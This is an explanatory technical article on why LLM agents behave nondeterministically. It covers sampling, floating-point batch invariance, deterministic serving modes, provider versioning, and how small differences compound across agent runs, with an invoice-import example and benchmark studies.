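# Losing determinism when software components become adaptive agents

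## What fixed code guarantees and what changes when an agent replaces it

Conventional software consists of instructions that programmers write before the program runs, including instructions for handling faults. Engineers have begun to hand parts of that work to agent components. In an agent component, a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives) chooses the next action, calls tools such as a database query or a web request, and reads the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. Such a component can get past a fault that no programmer foresaw, but nobody specifies its actions in advance, and it may act differently in two runs from the same starting point.

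For example, an accounting program might request new invoices from a supplier's API (the interface through which one program requests data from another) every night at two o'clock. It reads the "amount" field in each invoice and records that sum in the company's ledger as money owed. One night the supplier replaces "amount" with two fields, "gross_amount" for the total with sales tax and "net_amount" for the total without it.

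### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable

A component is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, starting state and configuration. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) writes a deterministic step as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, where the present state $s_k$ and the input $x_k$ fully determine the next state.

Whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) borrows a distinction from high-performance computing between external determinism, where the final results are identical, and internal determinism, where the step-by-step record is identical too. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran an agent 100 times on a small contract-classification task, and the most common record appeared in only 56 runs. Yet the successful runs used the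 same tools in the same order and reached the same output nearly every time. The records differed in the wording of the plan the model wrote first, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

Behaviour is reproducible if an engineer can repeat it on demand. Determinism helps but is not enough, since even with the old import job, which is deterministic, nobody can rerun last night's import if nobody kept the supplier's response. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) treats reproducibility as a matter of degree. It distinguishes full reproducibility from a statistical kind, in which a second execution must match the first in a set share of its characters. The threshold is 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The prose threshold is so low that the average match between models from different providers, 0.114, exceeds it. Character matching is also a poor test for the invoice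 job, because a second run could differ from the first in only one field name and still put a different sum in the ledger.

Behaviour is predictable if the engineers could have described it in advance. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance* (Garland, James and Bradley, 2013) found that the memory and processor loads of some simple programs were easy to forecast and those of gcc, a widely used compiler, were hard, although all of them ran on the same deterministic machinery. Some nondeterministic programs are predictable too. If a program waits a random interval of up to two seconds before trying again, its engineers can still describe in advance everything that matters about its behaviour.

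### What ordinary code does when something fails

Most programming languages report errors by raising an exception, which interrupts the program and passes control to a handler, if the programmer wrote one. Without a handler, the program ends with an error message and a record of the line it had reached. Developers often choose to let this happen. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains that they commonly let a program crash when it can't get the memory it needs, because running out of memory is a more serious problem than one failed request. Engineers use the term "fail-fast" for the rule that a program should stop and report as soon as it detects a fault.

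Calls to other machines need more than this, since they may fail briefly and then work. A timeout limits how long the caller waits. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that the company's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, say one in a thousand requests, and set the limit to the measured response time that 99.9% of requests finish within. A retry sends the request again, usually after a pause that grows with each attempt (backoff) and includes some randomness (jitter) so that clients do not all retry at once. Retries are safe only when repeating the request does no harm. They also multiply across layers, so if each layer in a stack of five services tries three times, a failing database at the bottom receives 243 times its usual load.

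A circuit breaker guards against that sort of pile-up. In the sample code of Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014), a wrapper around a remote call counts failures and trips the breaker at the fifth. Every later call then returns an error immediately, without reaching the remote machine. After a set interval, the breaker lets one trial call through and resumes normal operation if that call succeeds. Operators usually want an alert when the breaker trips. A fallback gets the same result by a different mechanism, such as querying a database directly when its cache is down.

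Someone wrote each of these rules and chose its numbers, and a colleague can read them before anything breaks. None of them would keep the invoice import from failing, because the supplier's server answers promptly and reports success, and a retry would fetch the same response. The program tries to read the "amount" field, doesn't find it, and raises an exception.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which in outline is the loop behind every agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when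 the model returns a final message, which may be after hundreds of calls. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from first prompt to final state. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

In conventional code, an exception moves control to a handler or ends the program. In this loop, the text of an error joins the prompt like any other tool result, and the model's continuation determines whether the agent repeats the call, changes the arguments, tries another tool, asks the user a question, or gives up. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gives an example close to the invoice case. An API's interface has changed, the API rejects the call, and the agent uses the error message to restructure the request and tries again. An improvised recovery is a response of this kind,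 which the agent devises at run time and no engineer wrote or reviewed beforehand.

### The morning after the field changes its name

The old import stops at the first invoice and alerts an engineer. This is a loud failure, meaning one that produces an explicit error. The alert gives the name of the missing field, the line of code and the time. From these she can work out that the supplier's response changed, that the ledger has no new entries and the older ones are untouched, and that the import will fail again tonight unless somebody acts. She does not know which new field corresponds to the old one, but the supplier can tell her. Meanwhile, no invoices have come in, and some payments may be late.

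With an agent in its place, the job finishes. The model reads the new response, picks "gross_amount" or "net_amount", and writes forty entries. The status is success and nobody receives an alert, so the engineer knows only that the import ran. A capable model may well choose correctly most of the time, and then the entries are right and on time. But if the ledger needed gross sums and the agent took net ones, every entry is a sixth too low at a tax rate of 20%. This is a quiet failure, a plausible but wrong result with no error attached. The trajectory, if anyone stored it, contains the choice, but nothing prompts anyone to open it. The engineer also can't infer tonight's choice from last night's, because sampling and rounding inside the model can change a close decision, so the ledger could hold gross sums for Monday and net sums for Tuesday.

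Fixed code can fail silently. If the original programmer had told the job to treat a missing amount as zero, it would have imported forty invoices with amounts of zero and reported success. But it would have done the same thing every night, and anyone could have read and tested the line responsible. An agent might also fill in zeros, or it might stop and ask, and the engineer cannot tell beforehand which it will do.

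### Practices that relied on the old behaviour

Most repairs start with reproducing the bug. The engineer feeds the old job a saved response, watches it fail, changes a line, and watches it pass. With agents, according to DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, variation accumulates from step to step, so a mistake that occurs an hour into a run is nearly impossible to reproduce by starting over. DBOS sells software that records such steps, which is a reason to discount its emphasis, but variation can accumulate in any agent loop because each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

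Regression tests are stored checks that engineers run after each change to a program. A failing test is supposed to mean that the change broke something. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so its failure is not reliable evidence of a new fault. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a count across 22,352 open-source projects that found 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186, or under 1%. Even at that rate, flaky tests cause problems. In a survey of 121 professional developers, which the same paper cites, the hardest parts were reproducing the flakiness and diagnosing its cause, and developers without dedicated tools tend to rerun the tests and dismiss the failure. A component that varies by design can make any test that touches it flaky, unless the test's author can find a property of the result that stays the same and check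 that instead.

Auditors need to know the reason for a result as well as the result itself. Dhage lists credit-risk reporting, clinical decision support, contract review and aviation checklists among the fields where people require a predictable, auditable procedure whether or not the final answer is right. With the old job, an auditor who wants to know why invoice 17 stands at 1,000 can find the line of code responsible, and that line explains every other invoice too. With the agent, the auditor has a trajectory that explains only that night's run.

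Certification is the practice that depends most on determinism. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) points out that a deterministic model has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so it defines correct behaviour. Engineers can derive tests from the model and compare the real system with it. A model that permits many behaviours is less useful for this, because many results might be correct. Aircraft control systems use synchronous programming languages, which keep concurrent steps deterministic, and Lee argues that such designs are easier to validate and therefore to certify.

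### The objection that software was never deterministic

Haldar, who defends programming with language models, thinks the contrast is exaggerated. He argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that computing has always relied on parts that vary. Libraries update unexpectedly, garbage collection (the automatic reclaiming of memory) starts at unpredictable times, and threads (sequences of instructions running side by side on shared memory) interleave in a different order each time. He argues that engineers have built dependable systems from such parts and can do the same with language models, using clear specifications, tests and human review. *"Determinism" is the Biggest Cope in AI Adoption* (2026) adds a theoretical argument. Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can verify meaningful properties of programs in general. The paper concludes that nobody could ever guarantee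 error-free software, and that people who reject language models for being nondeterministic are confusing repeatability with correctness.

Fixed code can be nondeterministic too. In *The problem with threads*, Lee (2006) calls threads "wildly nondeterministic". His group wrote multithreaded code in 2000, had concurrency experts review it, and ran tests that exercised every line. The code was in wide use until April 2004, when it deadlocked, meaning that its threads permanently blocked one another. Code without threads can also be nondeterministic. The C language lets the compiler evaluate a function's arguments in any order, so the call foo(a=1, a=2) may leave a at 1 or at 2, as Edwards notes in *On Determinism*.

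Determinism does not guarantee correctness, and Dhage scores the two separately because a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible. But engineers rely on repeatability to check correctness. Although Rice's theorem rules out a single tool that judges all programs, they can still test the import job on a particular response. If the job is deterministic, the result holds whenever that response, state and configuration recur. The same test on the agent shows only whether that one run was correct.

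The larger answer concerns where the variation ends up. In Edwards's account a deterministic system may make choices, even while it runs, provided they do not affect its observed outputs. He writes this as

$$p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i),\, b)$$

where $s$ is the program, $c$ the choices that the compiler and other machinery make, $i$ the inputs that count, and $e$ everything else in the environment, such as the load on the processor. The output that matters, $d(s, i)$, depends on the program and its inputs alone. The choices and the environment can alter only $b$, the rest of the behaviour, such as how long the program takes or how much power it draws.

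Garbage collection and caching normally belong in $b$, because they affect when the import finishes but not the sums. A library update changes $s$, but engineers can hold a library at a fixed version. Threads and networks are more dangerous because timing can affect $d$, as when two updates arrive in the wrong order and the older value overwrites the newer one. Engineers treat this as a defect, so they add locks and repair flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which presents a system for generating such repairs, found that random thread scheduling was the most common cause of flaky tests in an industrial codebase. Amazon goes further and gives each machine the same jitter every time for its scheduled work, so that an overload recurs in a pattern people can recognise.

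An agent's choice of action belongs in $d$. Its output is the choice itself, such as whether to enter 1,000 or 1,200 in the ledger. Engineers install the agent to make such choices, so they cannot remove the variation as a bug without losing some of the benefit. Some variation is harmless, like the wording of Dhage's plans. Mandl and colleagues therefore ask which differences persist into later processing, instead of whether two runs produced the same text.

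Sirjani, in *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism*, would treat timing and action alike. She sees concurrency, the environment and the behaviour of people or AI as choices within a set of possibilities, and engineering as narrowing that set. This works as a formalism, but it assumes that somebody can write the set down. For two threads, the possible orders follow from the code, however many there are. For the import agent, the set includes anything its tools permit, such as a currency conversion nobody asked for or an email to the supplier. Haldar's remedy has a similar problem. He observes that programming is an easy case for language models because one can run the generated code and compare the result with the intended one. When there are two plausible sums of money, nobody can make that comparison until somebody writes down which one the ledger needs.

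## Why the same prompt can produce different text

The invoice agent may enter the gross sum one night and the net sum the next, even if its prompt and the supplier's response are identical. One reason is that most services deliberately choose each piece of text partly at random. An engineer can sometimes switch that randomness off, but the model's calculations may still produce slightly different results from one request to the next. When two candidates for the next piece of text have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one is chosen.

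### From scores to a chosen token

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that OpenAI's *Advanced usage* puts at about four characters of English each. At every position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the tokens with the highest logits. A piece of code called the sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next position.

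Suppose the invoice agent is about to name a field and three tokens are in contention: "gross" with a logit of 4.01, "net" with 4.00 and "total" with 1.00. Their probabilities at several temperatures are:

| Temperature | "gross" | "net" | "total" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 48.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 49.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature soon eliminates "total" but barely separates the two close candidates. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving software instead takes the token with the highest logit. This greedy choice picks "gross" every time as long as the logits stay the same.

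Usually one candidate for the next token is clearly more probable than the others. A sample response in OpenAI's API reference lists log probabilities for the tokens in a short greeting. Converted to percentages, "Hello" has a probability of about 73% and "Hi" about 27%, but two tokens later "How" has more than 99.99%. A long text therefore contains many positions where the choice is practically certain and fewer where it is open.

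Random sampling can be repeatable too. Computers usually draw random numbers from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. This is harder on a server that handles many requests together, because the result depends on how the requests consume the random numbers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, solves this. It uses the seed to compute a separate random amount for each token, adds that amount to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once the seed is fixed, the choice depends only on the logits, so any remaining variation must come from them.

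Developers are losing access to the temperature setting. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the setting but ignore it, according to Schmalbach, a software developer who blogged about Google's migration guide. An application that relied on temperature 0 therefore keeps running, and nobody learns that the setting has stopped working.

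### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1. The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, and the format holds only about sixteen digits, so adding 0.1 to it changes nothing. If the two large numbers cancel first, the 0.1 remains. This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The paper also reports that adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all of them tiny.

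A model computes its logits by summing many products in each layer, and each layer uses the rounded results of the one before. Many models do much of this in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, which is more than the gap of 0.01 between "gross" and "net". Greedy choice removes the randomness of sampling but makes close decisions more sensitive to rounding. Suppose that adding in a different order changes the rounding and raises the logit of "net" by 0.02. At temperature 1, the probability of "net" rises by only half a percentage point. At temperature 0, the agent goes from never choosing "net" to always choosing it.

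A common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests is thread timing. Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have many cores working at once. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. This makes results vary.

But Thinking Machines Lab points out that the computation of logits normally contains no atomic adds. Each core can usually compute whole sums by itself because there are enough of them to keep all the cores busy. Where several cores must share a sum, the software can combine their partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. If thread timing were responsible, repeating the same calculation on one machine would produce different results. The company's engineers multiplied the same two matrices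 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

The order of additions changes with the number of requests the server handles together. Servers group requests into batches because this is much more efficient than running them one at a time. The programs that carry out individual operations on the GPU, called kernels, divide their work according to batch size. With 500 lists of 100 numbers to add and 100 cores, a kernel can give each core five complete lists. With a single list, this approach would leave 99 cores idle, so the kernel may instead split the list into five groups of 20, add up the groups in parallel, and then add the five subtotals. Both procedures are deterministic, but they round at different points.

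Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the result, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example is extreme because the numbers ranged from -1,000 to 1,000, which made the intermediate sums very large.

Most kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests are processed with it. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so traffic on the server can alter the logits that a customer's prompt produces. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same requests in the same groupings would give the same results, but no customer controls what the others send. In Edwards's equation, the other customers' requests belong to $e$, the part of the environment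 that should be irrelevant, but they affect $d$, the output that matters. Models served from CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The temperature was 0 and each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

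All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first split did no harm, but it is an example of a close decision. Most of the variety must have come from later splits, since 992 completions were still identical after this one. When the engineers substituted batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

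The experiment covers one prompt and one model, and the figure of 80 would change with the traffic on the server. The result after the fix is more informative than that figure, because removing the dependence on batch size removed all of the variation. If thread timing had played any part, some variation would have remained.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short completions with the ordinary kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) took 42. The company's engineers had put little work into speed, so these times probably overstate how much determinism itself slows the server.

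### Making every run add in the same order

A batch-invariant kernel performs the additions for a given request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For attention, it does this by splitting a long sum into pieces of a fixed size. An ordinary kernel dividing 1,000 entries among four cores cuts them into four pieces of 250, but on a busier server it might make two pieces of 500. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. If every kernel in the model is batch-invariant, a prompt produces the same logits whatever other requests are in the batch.

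In under a year, this technique went from a blog post to a built-in mode of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used serving program. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. The mode applies to a whole batch even if only one request needs it. In one test, eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but the total fell to 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer.

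The LLM-42 system keeps the fast kernels and checks the text afterwards. It relies on the fact that rounding rarely changes a token. In a test of 350 requests, run one at a time and then again in mixed batches, the two versions commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, although little matched after that. LLM-42 writes a stretch of text, for example 32 tokens, at full speed, then runs the same model over it again in a window of fixed size. The size is fixed because most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. The system releases the tokens on which both passes agree. At the first disagreement, it takes the token from the second pass, discards the rest of the stretch, and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored for these tokens with those from the second pass, because the first-pass results could carry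 rounding differences into later text.

The guarantee covers the tokens of requests that ask for it, and other requests skip the second pass. With one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed determinism, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens and was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. Longer windows make better use of the GPU but waste more work when a token fails the check. The system recomputed about 7% of its output with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows, so LLM-42 checks short windows from several requests together. This approach depends on the claim about kernels, an engineering observation with known exceptions. One common method of combining results from several GPUs adds numbers in an order that depends on their position in the batch, so operators who want the guarantee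 have to replace it.

### A definition, and modes that do not meet it

Batch size is not the only thing that varies on a busy server. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time, and reading and writing can use different kernels. The server may also read a long prompt in several pieces. It stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in the KV cache, reuses them when another request begins with the same text, and discards them when memory runs short. Agents encounter these variations constantly because each turn of the agent loop sends back the earlier conversation with a new tool result at the end. The model then either reads the text it wrote in earlier turns or reuses the cached results for it.

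Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, a paper from Duke University, define determinism for the system as a whole. They first fix a configuration, which comprises the model's weights (its trained parameters), the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. They then consider two executions, $E_1$ and $E_2$, of a server with that configuration. A request $r_1$ in the first and a request $r_2$ in the second have the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler. The server is deterministic if, for every such pair,

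$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(E_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(E_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(E_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(E_1)$$

The view of a request is the sequence of logits and tokens that the server produced for it, excluding other requests and timing. The symbol $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of". If one execution stopped early, its output must match the start of the longer output, with every logit identical bit for bit. The definition does not require the output to be correct or the server to finish.

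In September 2026 the researchers reported tests of the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard. They tested each mode on two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with two sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. The tests varied the batch, how the server split the prompt into pieces for reading, whether the model had read or written the preceding text, and whether the cache was empty or already held the beginning of the prompt.

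With Llama, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. The exception was SGLang with the Triton kernels, which passed every test of batches and prompt pieces but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between read and written text. With Gemma, every configuration failed in every category:

| Deterministic mode, running Gemma | Batch | Prompt in pieces | Read or written | Reused cache |
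|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The standard is strict, because a difference in the last bit of one logit counts as a mismatch even if the text stays the same. Qin and colleagues therefore don't call every mismatch a bug. vLLM's developers also promise less than the full definition requires, and they call their mode only "batch-invariant". But with Gemma, that mode failed the batch test as well. Engineers who have confirmed that a mode works with one model therefore have to test it again with the next.

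Vosti, the researchers' own server, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It selects its kernels at startup, based on the model and the hardware, and never adjusts them to the traffic. The researchers also proved that it meets the definition. They first assumed only that each kernel always gives the same result for the same request. Under that assumption, if every result in the cache equals what the model would compute from scratch, this remains true after the server's next step, and the logits from that step depend only on the request's text so far. Two runs with the same text and sampler state therefore produce the same next token, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. The researchers then justified the assumption with an automatic prover, which establishes that a kernel performs the same operations in the same order whether it processes a request in a batch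 or alone.

The proof assumes, without verifying, that some components are correct, including the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU and the link between the two parts. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and than either program in its ordinary mode. Even so, it shows that the variation comes from how people serve language models, not from the models themselves, and that operators can have determinism if they accept slower generation.

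### What hosted providers promise

Only the server's operator can use these remedies. A company that rents access to a model depends on the provider's promises, which are weak.

In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration of its servers. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched, OpenAI expected outputs to be "mostly" identical, and it warned that the configuration might change a few times a year. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, cautions that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. OpenAI now marks both as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them. Its newer interface, the Responses API, has no seed setting, as a developer points out in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum. Developers must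 use that interface if they want GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol to call tools, so an agent built on either model can fix neither its temperature nor its seed.

Google still offers a seed for some models, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeatable output with a seed as best-effort, not guaranteed. It also says that a small amount of variation is possible at temperature 0. Anthropic tells customers who used temperature 0 for determinism that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

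Providers make stronger commitments about keeping the model itself unchanged. Anthropic says in *Model IDs and versioning* that it will not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that it will release any update under a new one. This commitment does not cover the systems around the model, including request routing, safety filters and sampling logic, and changes to them occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a customer notices a stable model behaving differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is such a change.

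OpenAI lets customers "lock in a specific version" of a model by using what it calls a snapshot. Its older snapshots have dates in their names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name for the current model, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. The list covers both snapshots and aliases, which are names that a provider can point at a different model, so a customer cannot tell from the name alone whether gpt-6-astra will always refer to the same version.

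Providers do change which model an alias points to. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to it, according to a copy of Google's release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). If the invoice agent used that alias, a different model handled the import that night, with no change to the company's code and no error. Google had announced the change, but only someone who read the release notes would have known. Using a fixed version avoids this only until the provider shuts that version down. OpenAI, for instance, set July 23, 2026 as the end date for gpt-5.1-codex. Every customer eventually has to switch to another model, which may decide close cases differently.

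### What bitwise determinism leaves open

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on its own machine, with an open-weight model and a server like Vosti. Identical requests now produce identical text if the definition's conditions hold, the first of which is an unchanged configuration. A new GPU or an updated library may add numbers in a different order. Identical requests are then guaranteed to produce the same text as each other, but not the same text as before the change. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes the same limit in model training, which engineers can make repeatable on one platform and one software release but generally not between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

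The other condition is an identical prompt, which the invoice agent hardly ever receives. Each night's prompt contains a new date, new invoices and the latest tool results, any of which may shift the logits of "gross" and "net" by far more than rounding does. The agent can take the gross sum on Monday and the net sum on Tuesday even if the arithmetic is fully reproducible, so a test on Monday's prompt does not show what the agent will do with Tuesday's.

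Determinism at this level removes one source of the small differences that can grow over a long run. It also lets the engineer resend Monday's prompt with one word changed and know that any difference in the answer comes from that word, provided she kept the exact prompt and has changed nothing on the machine. She doesn't need a deterministic model just to see Monday's run again, because she can replay it from recorded responses.

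## How small differences become different runs and results

When a language model writes a single answer, one changed token affects only the text that follows it. In an agent's run, a changed token can also change which tool the agent calls and what the tool returns. The call and its result both go into the prompt for the next step, so two runs that began identically can soon have different information in their prompts.

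### From a choice of words to a broken program

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this divergence in two runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The agent had to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programs could loop over the pages directly.

Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but different tool calls followed. In the first run, the model searched a single file, whose path it had assumed correctly, but then inserted the method in a place where it broke Python's syntax, and the run failed. In the second run, the model searched a whole directory, which led it to examine more of the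 code and find the right place for the method.

One pair of runs cannot prove that the wording caused the failure, since another run with the same opening might have succeeded. But it does illustrate how a difference spreads. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, write the agent's history as

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_{t+1}$$

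where $h_t$ is everything in the prompt at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $o_{t+1}$ is what comes back, and $\oplus$ means "followed by". The model chooses each action from the whole history. An early difference therefore stays in the prompt for the rest of the run, unless the surrounding program shortens the history.

### Differences that come from outside the model

A difference can also enter through $o_{t+1}$. A web page may have changed since the last run, the clock may have passed midnight, or another user may have edited a record the agent reads. Two runs can then diverge even if the model is deterministic.

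Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one experiment, they ran three small open-weight models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant arithmetic. If this had made the runs identical, each task would have had the same result every time. But the agent using a small Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of attempts, and it succeeded in all three attempts on only 16.6% of tasks.

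Some of the remaining variation may be numerical, because batch invariance does not cover every source of rounding differences. The desktop is another likely source. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast such agents work, shows two screenshots taken 5.8 seconds apart, after an agent had opened a "Save As" window. The window appears only in the second, although the agent did nothing in between. An agent that receives the first screenshot has a reason to try again or wait, while one that receives the second can type a file name.

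Cosmetic changes to the desktop can change an agent's results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues varied the desktop's appearance without affecting the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

### Fifty choices in a row

Suppose a run consists of 50 choices, and two runs have a 0.98 probability of making the same choice each time. The probability that they agree on all 50 is

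$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so about 64% of pairs separate somewhere. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, meaning that the probability of a match is 0.98 whatever happened earlier. Real runs are different. Once two runs have made different choices, they have different prompts, and the probability that their next choices match will usually be lower. That does not affect the 36%, because one mismatch is enough to end the shared path, but it does mean that separated runs tend to drift further apart.

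A different path can still lead to the same result, as with Dhage's contract agent, whose records varied mostly in wording. The consequences depend on how much later work relies on the choice. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, describes a case similar to the invoice import. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to enter the company Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program, then record two invoices, a payment and a journal entry for it. The agent also filled in a contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez, with the company as a detail.

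The agent attached all the later records to that customer. A balance report then showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. The customer entry was worth only one of the benchmark's 33 points, but four later checks worth nine points also failed.

Shi and colleagues also use a formula like the one above. If a task has 12 checks and each passes independently with probability 0.95, all 12 pass only 54% of the time. They conclude that near-zero completion rates on long tasks are "a mathematical inevitability". Their own example gives reason to doubt this, because its checks did not fail independently but together. When failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have no failures for the same average pass rate, so the formula can underestimate how often every check passes.

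### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary in practice using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software. An agent has to change the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check the repair. The researchers tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for programming) and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two agent programs, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these twelve configurations on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

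Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tests an agent once, changes it and tests it once more could therefore see a three-point improvement even if the change had no effect. In all six pairings of model and program, the scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature.

Runs also diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 with greedy decoding at temperature 0. Even token 56 is very near the start of a trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because differences have more time to grow, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths to test this.

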